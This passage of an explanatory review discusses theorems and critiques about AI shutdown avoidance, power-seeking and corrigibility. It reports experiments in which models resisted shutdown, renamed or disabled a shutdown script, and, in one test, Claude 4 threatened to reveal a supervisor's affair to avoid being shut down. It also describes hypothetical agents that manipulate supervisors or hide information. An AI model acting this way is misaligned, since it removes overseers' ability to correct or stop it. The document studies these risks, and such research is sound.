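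Now suppose the agent enters a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to other states, none of which it visited in training. Shuffling the rewards of those new states doesn't change its behavior in training, so every shuffle is still compatible with what it learned. The same swaps as before apply. If the agent can keep returning to any of n new states, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% when there are nine such states.

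The agent must also be patient enough to prefer staying on. In this model, it receives the shutdown reward only once but receives another state's reward on every visit, so repeated visits to that state must be worth more than one visit's reward after discounting. If the agent reaches the state on its second step and returns every two steps, this requires a discount factor γ above about 0.62. For the same rewards, this model favors staying on more than Turner and colleagues' does, because their off state gives its reward on every step.

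Krakovna and Kramar list several other simplifying assumptions. Two especially strong ones are that training gives the agent a goal at all and that each of the compatible goals is equally likely.

Turner's own later view casts doubt on the first. In 2022 he argued that a trained system does not necessarily pursue reward. During training, rewards determine how the network's internal settings are adjusted, which shapes how it behaves in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli note that this does not ensure the network will try to maximize reward outside training. A theorem about most reward functions therefore doesn't directly describe trained systems, though it would still be relevant if training gave them other goals that varied in a similar way.

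In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines someone who finds an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Most people would walk away, because past experience has taught them not to steal or be cruel, and listing more bad options hardly changes how likely they are to do so. Thorstad argues that modern AI models also learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honor shutdown requests may do so in a situation it has never seen.

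This is a good reason not to treat 90% as the probability that a real system would resist shutdown. But we can't assume that training would prevent resistance, since the CoinRun agent learned a goal its developers had not intended. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that broader training narrows the range of likely mistakes. Determining how far it narrows that range for shutdown requests requires empirical evidence, which the counting argument doesn't provide.

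### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

An agent that successfully resists shutdown has removed its supervisor's check on whether it keeps running. Maximal power would also require removing all the supervisor's other checks, and disempowering humanity would require far more. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues go from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at everyone else's expense "without extended argument", though they did label that step a conjecture.

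Thorstad also argues that the usual case for AI risk uses shutdown avoidance to explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them. Shutdown avoidance can't also explain why the agent would want to disempower them, unless disempowering everyone is the best way to avoid being shut down. For many agents it would not be, since a robot that wants to finish a chess game, for example, might only need to hide a plug.

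One could try to fill the gap by arguing that agents want to keep their options open and that people might close some of them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work both Thorstad and Tarsney discuss, finds that agents with unknown goals may be biased toward choices that preserve options. But this bias is much weaker than a drive for control. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might also close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent can prefer to have an option without wanting to make it as secure as possible.

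Thorstad argues that AI agents, like the person who would not rob a bank, may have several goals, including respect for human preferences. An action that helps with one goal can conflict with others, and a catastrophe for humanity would set back many goals. Predicting that an agent would cause one requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

#### Counting sheep

Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. He proposes replacing the single off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely within it but can never leave, and it only does harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there.

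Suppose there are ten final states outside and the rewards are independent and uniform. A single off state would be optimal for one reward function in 11, or about 9%. If Dreamland instead has 90 states where the agent can stay, one of them is optimal for 90% of reward functions. Taken at face value, this means developers could make most agents harmless by giving them many different states in Dreamland where they can stay.

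A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting 12 sheep and counting 13. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this reply abandons the method of counting states. If 90 dreams can amount to one outcome, many states outside the dreams might also amount to only a few. The defender needs a reason to think that the outcomes available to a running agent differ in ways likely to matter for its goals. This assumption about goals is plausible for an agent active in the real world, but the theorems were supposed to need very few such assumptions.

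#### Possible goals and likely goals

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled goals reveal much about any actual agent. His example is someone who values helping an elderly woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't show the person could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most shuffles favor a crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit one.

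This objection is persuasive against any claim that goals are likely because they make up most of the possible ones. It is less persuasive against the claim that developers can't confidently rule out a dangerous goal before releasing a system. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. A much lower probability could also matter, but the theorems don't provide an estimate.

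Arguments about misaligned AI are meant to help fill this gap. The argument is that if developers give an agent slightly wrong goals, it may pursue them at humanity's expense. Thorstad replies that small errors would not be enough. An AI system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To pursue its goals at humanity's expense, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that nothing else mattered.

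Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would make such crude mistakes, because language models already understand much about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research, it said no and explained why. In a reply to this type of argument, Turner argues in his thesis that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it, because knowing human values is different from having the goal of acting on them. GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what the model understands and how it talks, but weaker evidence of how a much more capable agent would act.

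### When power is worth the risk

Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, also objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is trivially useful, and the claim that agents would want it becomes uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that some of his results are elementary, but argues that they are still informative because they cover more specific goals, such as gathering information. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so the information can only add to its choices.

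Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks how much it helps predict an agent's behavior depends on the agent's circumstances. It helps most with agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less in a world of many rivals like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to total control. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

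A calculation, which is not Tarsney's, shows how much the chance of success matters. If an agent's best possible outcome has a value of 1, a failed attempt to gain absolute power has a value of 0, and making no attempt has an expected value of u, then the agent does better to try only if its chance of success is greater than u. A fairly content agent with a u of 0.9 needs a better than 90% chance. If u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across agents, 95% of them would try when the chance of success is 95%, but only 1% would try when it is 1%.

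The calculation assumes that failure is as bad as the agent's worst outcome and that success brings its best one. More agents would seek maximal power if failure were less bad. But u might be close to 1 for many agents. An agent that is easy to please, or whose supervisor already permits nearly everything it wants, has little to gain even when success is almost certain, so it would not take much of a risk to get absolute power, even if it had no objection to having it.

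An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, as a person might refuse to lie even when lying would benefit them. Tarsney acknowledges that such an agent might turn down absolute power even if having it would serve the agent's other goals. He suggests that if nothing is known about an agent's values, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so the overall tendency toward power could remain. But developers know something about the agents they build and can try to train them to be averse to seeking power. Because Tarsney assumes ignorance about agents' goals, his results don't show whether that training would work.

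### Trying to shut models down

Experiments can test how AI systems respond to shutdown without assuming how goals are distributed. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a list of math problems, and each model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model saw a message saying that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

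Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He is more struck by the results when the prompt told them to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt added that they should comply even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

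Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, created the original setting. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why models resist there. They built a similar version and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the model complied immediately.

| What the instructions or setting included | Immediate compliance |
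|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to comply if a shutdown message appeared | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown took precedence over everything else, with a reminder to keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model had finished its task | 100% |

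The 7% figure comes from a strict measure that counted anything except running the command immediately as failure to comply. Many failures were attempts to submit answers early or save work, but some runs involved sabotage. Even when told to comply, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

The clearest instructions also ended resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, across 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that resistance in this setting came from conflicting instructions. The user had told the model to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning referred to the need to complete its task or save its progress. The model complied every time it expected deletion, which is when a survival drive should have been strongest.

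They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. When they tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own version, those prompts were less effective than the ones they had written. They also did not rule out a mild preference for survival, which would be hard to detect in a setting where small changes in wording have such large effects. They saw more evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm, than of models pursuing their own agenda.

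#### Finishing a task and wanting to survive

A commenter on the Google DeepMind study objected that it had tested for an innate urge to survive, which instrumental convergence does not require. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from achieving some other goal, and the models appeared to be resisting for that reason. On this view, clear instructions worked because the models currently prioritize following instructions, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a more capable agent might find.

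One of the researchers replied that a model may work out that shutdown would stop it from finishing the task a user has just given it. Training would have to go further to produce a model that tries to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher no longer considered the experiment evidence of this general tendency, because task-specific reasoning and ordinary instruction-following could fully explain the results.

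Both points are sound. The robot described earlier, which hid its plug, also had no wish to survive. It was only rewarded for each step at the chessboard, so the lack of a survival drive doesn't make an agent safe. But the models stopped resisting when they were clearly told that shutdown took priority, which counts against the idea that they put completing a task above everything else. These results fit an agent that weighs several aims and resists shutdown when its instructions leave unclear how to balance them.

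Thorstad accepts that the experiments support a modest claim, that some leading systems will sometimes resist shutdown. He gives four reasons not to infer that they would do so when their actions threatened humanity:

- Nothing in the task could have caused significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- After explicit instructions, most of the problem came from Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions and explanations removed the effect in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

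The reason based on Grok 4 is weaker than the others. Without explicit instructions, the three most capable of the 13 models resisted almost every time, and agents will not always have instructions that cover their situation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also did not test Grok 4, so their results can't show that their wording would have worked on it. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so neither study can show whether greater capability has since made resistance more or less common.

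Another experiment came closer to an attempt to disempower a supervisor. Thorstad recounts that Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown, which was an attempt to capture the supervisor rather than remove them.

#### What a test of maximal power would need

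These findings show that capable agents will sometimes resist a shutdown that would interrupt their work. But the agents could gain only a finished task or continued operation. None had a realistic chance of gaining the power to bring about almost any outcome they chose, which is when Tarsney expects agents with very different goals to find power tempting. A model that sabotages a script to answer a few more math problems might have no interest in anything beyond them, and accepting shutdown in the same setting gives up so little that it reveals little about what a model would do if it could gain much more.

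Researchers could test this more directly by offering agents power that their task does not require. They could let an agent finish its work under supervision, give it a way to gain extra computers or escape future oversight, and vary the chance of success and the penalty for failure. An agent that took only what it needed would be behaving like the robot that wants to win on Saturday. If an agent kept acquiring control after its task was secure, that would be much better evidence of a general drive for power.

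Such a test could safely offer only simulated power, and a model might recognize the simulation. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. It did so in 89% of the failures that followed an instruction to accept shutdown.

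## Why the argument makes corrigibility hard

A corrigible agent lets its supervisor redirect it even when carrying on would serve its own goal better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once called this property "anti-natural". In his view, it is very hard to design an agent that plans coherently and lets people switch it off without also giving it a reason to manipulate them into switching it off. In 2021 Turner could find no formal analysis of the problem, so he wrote one, posting as TurnTrout, in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms characterize agents that maximize expected utility.)

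### Accepting correction or disabling it

Turner's agent has ten time steps and gets a reward that depends only on which of three places, A, B or C, it finishes at. It starts at B. On its first step it can disable correction, which leaves it free to finish at any of the three. If it does anything else, its supervisor replaces its policy with one that goes to A. For the chess robot, A could be the shelf where the owner puts it away, B the board and C the charger.

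Turner calls an agent *weakly corrigible* to this correction if at least one of its optimal policies accepts it, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do. An agent that is only weakly corrigible is indifferent between accepting the correction and not accepting it, so its goal gives it no reason to accept.

Suppose the reward can depend on whether the agent disabled correction. The four possible endings are then A after correction, and A, B or C after disabling it. Accepting correction is strictly best only if "A after correction" has the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways, each representing a different goal, and accepting is strictly best for six of them, or 1/4. If two endings share the highest reward, accepting is never strictly best, because at least one of them requires disabling correction. The share of goals that favor accepting is therefore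 at most 1/4 for any set of rewards. With n places there are n + 1 endings, and the share is at most 1/(n + 1).

If the reward depends only on the place, accepting correction can never be strictly best, because an agent that disables correction can still go to A, as well as to B or C. Accepting ties for best when A has the highest reward. If all three rewards differ, this is true for 1/3 of the ways to assign them to the places, or 1/n with n places. If k places share the highest reward, the fraction rises to k/n. Because of the tie, these reward functions are only weakly corrigible, although Turner's post at one point calls them strictly corrigible.

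With a thousand places to end up, about one goal in a thousand favors or even tolerates the correction. The problem is worse than that ratio suggests, as Turner noted in a later edit, because an agent with a single favorite place accepts correction to A only when it would have gone to A anyway, so the supervisor has not redirected it. Correction makes a difference only if the agent values several places exactly equally, and Turner thought it unnatural to have to balance rewards so precisely.

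The count also assumes that the supervisor's correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. If the agent could get the supervisor to send it to any of the three places by behaving differently on the first step, there would be six endings, three of them after correction. Accepting correction would then be strictly best for 1/2 of the arrangements when all the rewards differ. (This figure is an original calculation.) But the agent would accept more often only because it could choose its own correction. Turner concluded that the incentive to avoid correction and the incentive to manipulate the people who give it have a common cause. The same arithmetic favors removing the supervisor when corrections are fixed and capturing the supervisor when the agent can influence them.

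### One goal for every correction

Supervisors want to be able to correct an agent in ways they haven't yet thought of. So suppose the agent must be strictly corrigible whether the supervisor chooses A, B or C.

If the reward depends only on the place, this is impossible. To accept correction to C strictly, the agent must satisfy

R(C) > max(R(A), R(B), R(C))

and R(C) cannot be greater than itself. Weak corrigibility to all three corrections is possible, but only if each reward is at least as high as the other two. All three are then equal, and the agent has no reason to do anything in particular.

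If the reward can depend on whether the agent disabled correction, it can be set so that the agent accepts every correction, but the agent may then provoke corrections that the supervisor didn't plan to make. Suppose the agent receives 5, 6 or 7 for finishing at A, B or C after correction, and 1, 2 or 3 for finishing there without it. The agent will accept every correction. But if the supervisor is satisfied and plans to leave the agent alone, and the agent can provoke a correction by misbehaving, it will do so, because even the least rewarding correction yields 5 and finishing without one yields at most 3. The rewards rank final states in the same order whatever the supervisor intends, so an agent that prefers corrected states will try to get itself corrected.

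A commenter on Turner's post objected that this lumps together two kinds of uncorrected agent, those that disabled correction and those that nobody wanted to correct. A goal could give a low reward only to agents that disabled correction. But the reward for agents that nobody wanted to correct would still have to equal the reward after correction. If it is higher, the agent has a reason to avoid correction by other means, such as hiding its mistakes, and if it is lower, the agent has a reason to provoke correction.

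The commenter proposed compensating the agent so that being corrected and keeping its old goal would be exactly tied. An agent that expected 10 from its old goal and expects 4 after a correction would have 6 added to its score. Turner replied that manipulation would still be tied for best. Another comment shows why that is a problem. Suppose the supervisor will decide on a correction tomorrow, but the agent could manipulate them into it today and then erase their memory of the manipulation. The results are identical, so an agent that values only results would rate both options equally and might take either.

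Another comment describes a hallway with a switch beside the supervisor. The agent should walk to the right end when the switch is set to R and to the left end when it is set to L. If the supervisor changes the setting twice, the agent passes the same spot in both directions. No fixed scoring of positions could produce this, because the agent would have to value the next spot to the right both more and less than the spot where it is standing. If the score also depended on the switch setting, the agent would prefer one setting and have a reason to interfere with the switch, unless both settings were worth exactly the same.

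### Scoring the route as well as the destination

These problems come from scoring only final outcomes. Another commenter argued that corrigibility is a preference about methods, and that people often care about how an outcome is reached as much as the outcome itself. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* similarly argues that corrigibility is hard to express as a preference over future states. Reward functions in a Markov decision process usually apply at every step, so a designer can penalize the act of disabling correction, whatever happens afterward.

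Turner passed on a simple rule of this kind, which he credited to a user of an online chat server. The agent scores 0 if it ever disables correction, and otherwise gets a positive reward that depends on where it ends up. Suppose A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent gets 1 if it is corrected to A and 0 if it disables correction, so it accepts the correction. It also has no reason to provoke a correction, since it can reach C by itself. The objection is therefore correct, and the impossibility result does not extend to rewards that depend on the agent's whole history.

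In reply, Turner called the rule "hacky" because it just picks out the bad action and forbids it. He noted that manipulation could still tie for best, and it could even be strictly better. If the agent can talk its supervisor out of the correction to A, it finishes at C and gets 3 instead of 1 without taking the forbidden action. A ban on removal alone leaves the agent with a reason to attempt capture, and a designer would have to anticipate every other way to end the check. The commenter who raised the objection answered that Turner might have shown that such prohibitions are unavoidable.

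Turner argues that rewarding the final action as well as the final state doesn't help, because the supervisor then has more possible corrections to choose from and the same contradiction arises. Another commenter doubted that any score for what actually happens could capture human control. Whether people control an agent depends on what would have happened if they had intervened, and a history in which nobody intervenes doesn't show this.

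A more recent design, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), accounts for this kind of counterfactual in its rewards. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates to the agent's goal and one that rejects them. For either version, the agent receives the value it could expect from that action if it rejected updates at no cost, plus a small bonus if it chooses the version that accepts them.

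Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target or take a detour to block shutdown signals. If shutdown signals had no effect, the direct path would be worth 10 and the longer detour 9. The risk of shutdown lowers the direct path's actual value to 6, so an ordinary agent takes the detour. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting updates, the transformed agent gets 10.1 for walking straight and accepting updates, 10 for walking straight and rejecting them, and at most 9.1 for the detour. It therefore walks straight and accepts updates.

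This agent considers only its immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later. The foresight it needs to act competently comes from the predicted values, so the design depends on accurately predicting what would happen if the agent could refuse updates without penalty.

Turner's later doubts about treating reward functions as goals extend to this post. In 2023 he called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The fractions 1/4 and 1/1000 are therefore not probabilities that a trained system will accept correction. The result still counts against any design that relies on an agent maximizing a score over final states.

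### The supervisor's influence as a measure of corrigibility

Whether an agent accepts one particular correction is a yes-or-no question. Turner also proposed a measure of degree, which he called policy-modification corrigibility. It applies to a game in which a person and an AI system act at the same time, and in which their actions can change each other's policies. His measure is

corrigibility = max I(π_H; π_AI)

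- π_H is the person's policy now, and π_AI is the agent's policy at some chosen later step.
- I is the information, in bits, that one policy carries about the other, given the current state and the agent's current policy.
- The maximum is over all probability distributions the person might use to choose among the policies they can think of.

The formula closely follows the one for empowerment, but it measures the supervisor's influence on the agent's later policy instead of the agent's influence on a sensor reading.

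If the supervisor in the correction environment can send the agent to A, B or C, and the agent accepts correction, the measure is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the agent disables correction, the measure is 0, because its later policy is the same whatever the supervisor wanted. The measure is also 0 if the agent leaves the switch alone but manipulates every supervisor into choosing A. Partial interference lowers the measure too. When a person chooses among four new policies, the measure is 2 bits if the agent doesn't interfere and 1 bit if it blocks half of all correction attempts at random.

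Turner separates manipulation from honest persuasion by asking whether the person could have chosen differently. When a seller tells people facts about red shoes, those who like red buy them and those who like blue buy blue ones. If everyone buys red shoes whatever color they like, the seller has manipulated them. Persuasion that people can ignore does not lower the measure, since they still have policies that lead to other results.

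He also listed several flaws in the measure:

- It does not require the agent to do what the person asks. An agent that always adopts the opposite of the requested policy scores as well as an obedient one.
- It ignores what a correction costs the person. An agent that kills its supervisor and then makes the change they had asked for could still get a high score.
- The agent could steer people toward changes that apply only in situations that will never occur. Turner thought this problem would disappear if people could install any policy they liked.

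The last problem resembles the case of the robot that gave a person a great deal of empowerment by giving them seven irrelevant switches. Turner's measure and empowerment both count distinguishable results, regardless of which ones matter. Turner concluded that his was hard to measure and would be unsafe for a smart AI system to maximize.

### Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, starts from an agent's preferences after training, so he needs no assumption about how rewards produce goals. Unlike the agents that Soares and colleagues analyzed, his agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility. It believes that someone may press its shutdown button at the next step, and it can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. These options change only the probability of shutdown, not how well things go for the agent if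 it is shut down or if it keeps running.

Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
2. It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would do next, and takes that into account.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
4. If two prospects are equally good, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
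5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

He proved that such an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running, and reliably try to cause shutdown if it prefers to be off. The third and fourth assumptions imply that how the agent came to be off or running doesn't affect how good that result is. The options then differ only in how likely each result is, so the agent chooses the option most likely to produce the result it prefers.

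Suppose the chess robot values running at 10 and being off at 4, and its owner would press the button with probability 0.3. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Lowering the probability to 0.1 would raise its expected value to 9.4, so it will do that if it can. If the two values were reversed, it would provoke its owner into pressing the button. It would have no reason to interfere only if the two values were exactly equal.

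#### Why useful agents are seldom indifferent

This result would not apply to an agent that had no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare. The theorem covers agents with complete preferences, meaning they can compare any two prospects. These agents lack a preference only when two prospects are exactly tied, so any small improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

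For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run, which ends in early shutdown, or a long one, and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. It can then be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, because it ranks all the long runs differently. There are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, so the agent is indifferent in at most six and has a preference about shutdown in the other 30 or more.

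An agent may interfere with the button even when doing so takes a lot of time or energy. Thornley's third theorem concerns agents that are willing to give up something now for a larger gain later, as any useful agent must be. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and regards a day without discoveries as no better or worse than being off. If it expects to be shut down tonight, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent that, as long as it can then discover 101 tomorrow. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice. Developers could make agents less patient, but that would also make them less useful.

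#### Training an agent to leave the button alone

Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on training agents to dislike manipulating the button, even though this option makes the third assumption look like the easiest to break. First, an agent might learn to avoid only the specific ways of blocking the button it met in training. It could still offer misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button or ask another agent for help. Second, the aversion might be strong enough to hold throughout training but too weak to hold when the agent finds an opportunity much bigger than any it had seen before.

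Thornley found no assumption that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would clearly keep it safe. He suggested incomplete preferences as a possible solution and has since worked on training agents to have them. The theorems give designers a list of conditions, at least one of which a corrigible agent has to break, but they don't show that corrigibility is impossible.

### Asking the agent to stop

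Thorstad replies with a story about his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting, he prefers to eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he prefers to drop it and does. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything, while the cases that matter for catastrophic risk are those in which people have asked it to stop.

He therefore adds a step to the model, in which a person may request shutdown before the agent acts. A request could change the agent's choice in two ways.

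A request to stop is evidence, because people who urgently ask an agent to stop may know about a danger it has missed. Suppose the robot values running at 10, being off at 4 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks running carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, running has an expected value of 8.99, and it prefers to stay on. If the request raises its estimate to 1%, the expected value falls to −0.1, and it prefers to be off. All of Thornley's assumptions can still hold, but they now imply that the robot will help bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad accepts this, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

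*It changes what the agent's actions mean.* An agent that respects people's wishes may care whether it has defied a request, even if it doesn't care about the button itself. It then violates the third assumption without any special training about buttons. Thorstad argues that developers would need to train a specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He thinks assuming such a disposition goes far beyond the plausible claim that agents won't always do what people want.

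The reply is persuasive about agents that already care about the harm people fear or about people's wishes. Thorstad recognizes that a defender of the theorem could argue that agents will be badly confused about morality, or won't care about people's preferences even when people state them emphatically. He asks for a defense of that assumption, and Thornley's proof doesn't provide one. But a developer who wants to rely on a shutdown button needs to assume the opposite, and the proof doesn't defend that assumption either.

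Another difficulty is that a robot that would obey a shutdown request may still have reason to prevent its owner from making one. Suppose the robot values running at 10, being off at 4 and running in defiance of its owner at 2. If the owner asks it to shut down, it does, because it prefers being off to defying them. But it prefers running without any request to both, so until the owner asks, it does best to make sure they never do, perhaps by hiding whatever would worry them.

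An agent that treats requests as evidence doesn't have this problem. If its owner asks it to stop on one day in 20, and the risks are as above, heeding those requests raises its expected value from 8.99 to about 9.2, so it has a reason to keep its owner informed. It has that reason only as long as it thinks its owner might know something it doesn't. An agent that respects people's wishes more broadly, beyond obeying their requests, would also want them to be free to make requests.

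### How much power a corrigible agent gives up

In the correction environment, every agent starts with the option to disable correction, so an agent that goes on to accept correction has the same abilities at that point as one that refuses. If rewards depend only on the place and are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that disables correction can expect 3/4 from the best of the three places, while one that accepts it is left with only A and can expect 1/2. The corrigible agent gives up an average of 1/4 by choosing to accept correction, though it could have taken maximal power until it made that choice.

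*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility paradoxical in a superintelligent agent for this reason, since the agent would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. The paper lists three ways to secure acceptance:

- The agent values accepting the constraints. According to the paper, this restates the alignment problem without solving it.
- Its architecture makes the constraints impossible to get around, which nobody has shown how to do at that level of capability.
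- It isn't capable enough to overcome them, in which case it isn't the kind of agent in question.

An agent held back by its architecture or its limits lacks maximal power, whereas one held back by its values may have that power and not use it. The paper leaves open whether an agent might reach such values through its own reasoning, for example because it recognizes that people's trust is useful.

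Accepting correction can reduce an agent's capability much less than it does in the correction environment, where the supervisor always intervenes. Suppose a supervisor instead sends the agent to A in one run out of 20 and otherwise leaves it alone. An agent that always accepts correction then averages 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.7375, less than 2% below the 0.75 it could get by disabling correction every time. The loss is larger than this average for goals that the supervisor would block every time.

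Corrigibility would require a greater sacrifice if we could secure it only by making agents less patient or less discriminating, as Thornley's theorems suggest might be the case. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to construct a corrigible version of nearly any goal without sacrificing performance. If that holds for capable agents, they could keep their skills and foresight and give up only the outcomes that a supervisor steps in to prevent.

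## Designs meant to separate capability from disempowerment

By definition, no design can give an agent absolute power while its supervisor can still block something. Designers can instead try to build a capable agent that has no reason to end the supervisor's check. An agent might want to end it because it thinks it knows better than its supervisor, it would gain power, it prefers running to being off, or updates would interfere with its goal. The designs below each try to remove one of these reasons or make the supervisor's power the agent's goal.

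### Uncertainty about what the supervisor wants

Clark's argument that agents have reason to weaken a check applies only if the agent expects to learn nothing from being overridden. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors introduced in 2017, the agent does expect to learn something. A person and an assistant have the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either approve the action or switch the assistant off.

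Suppose the chess robot could enter its owner in a tournament. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner would value this at 10 and a 40% chance that the owner would value it at −8. (These figures are an original illustration.) Its options have the following expected values:

- Entering the tournament at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the owner's decision: 0.6 × 10 = 6

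Waiting is best because the owner will approve the tournament if it is worth 10 and switch the robot off if it is worth −8. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working.

The robot would still wait if its owner made the wrong decision 10% of the time, since waiting would be worth about 5.1. But whether it defers to an owner who makes mistakes depends on how uncertain it is. If it is more than about 88% sure that the owner would like the tournament, it does better to enter without asking.

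The game also assumes that asking has no downside and that the assistant shares the person's payoff. Giving an agent that goal is itself a difficult open problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* points out.

#### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files and runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant writes code that works on only one of the two versions. The user knows which system is running, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has written. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

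| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user has to decide without knowing which code it is. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the user approves. The expected payoff is 1.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to 1.75, because the assistant no longer loses the 3 points available when version 1.0 code runs on a version 1.0 system. Therefore, an assistant that wants exactly what the user wants, and works for a perfectly rational user, does best by sometimes bypassing the off switch.

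Better communication can solve the problem. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had written, the user would approve only matching code, and the expected payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant able to communicate everything it has observed can leave every decision to the person. But partial remedies can make the assistant defer less often, whether they give the person more information, give the assistant less, or let the two exchange only short messages.

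They also proved that an assistant never needs to defer to a person if it already knows everything the person knows. A very capable agent might often know that much, or believe it does. Uncertainty about the goal therefore protects the supervisor's check least when the agent knows much more than the supervisor.

### Penalties for changes in power

Alexander Turner and two co-authors proposed attainable utility preservation in 2020. It discourages an agent from changing how well it could pursue a range of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't actually pursue. Nayebi extends the idea to agents that are unsure what state the world is in, with the penalty

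(1/k) × Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

- k is the number of auxiliary goals, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them.
- uᵢ scores each state from 0 to 1 on auxiliary goal i, for example by whether the off switch still works.
- E_b[uᵢ] is the expected score before the action, which is also the expected score if the agent does nothing.
- E_b′[uᵢ] is the expected score after the action.

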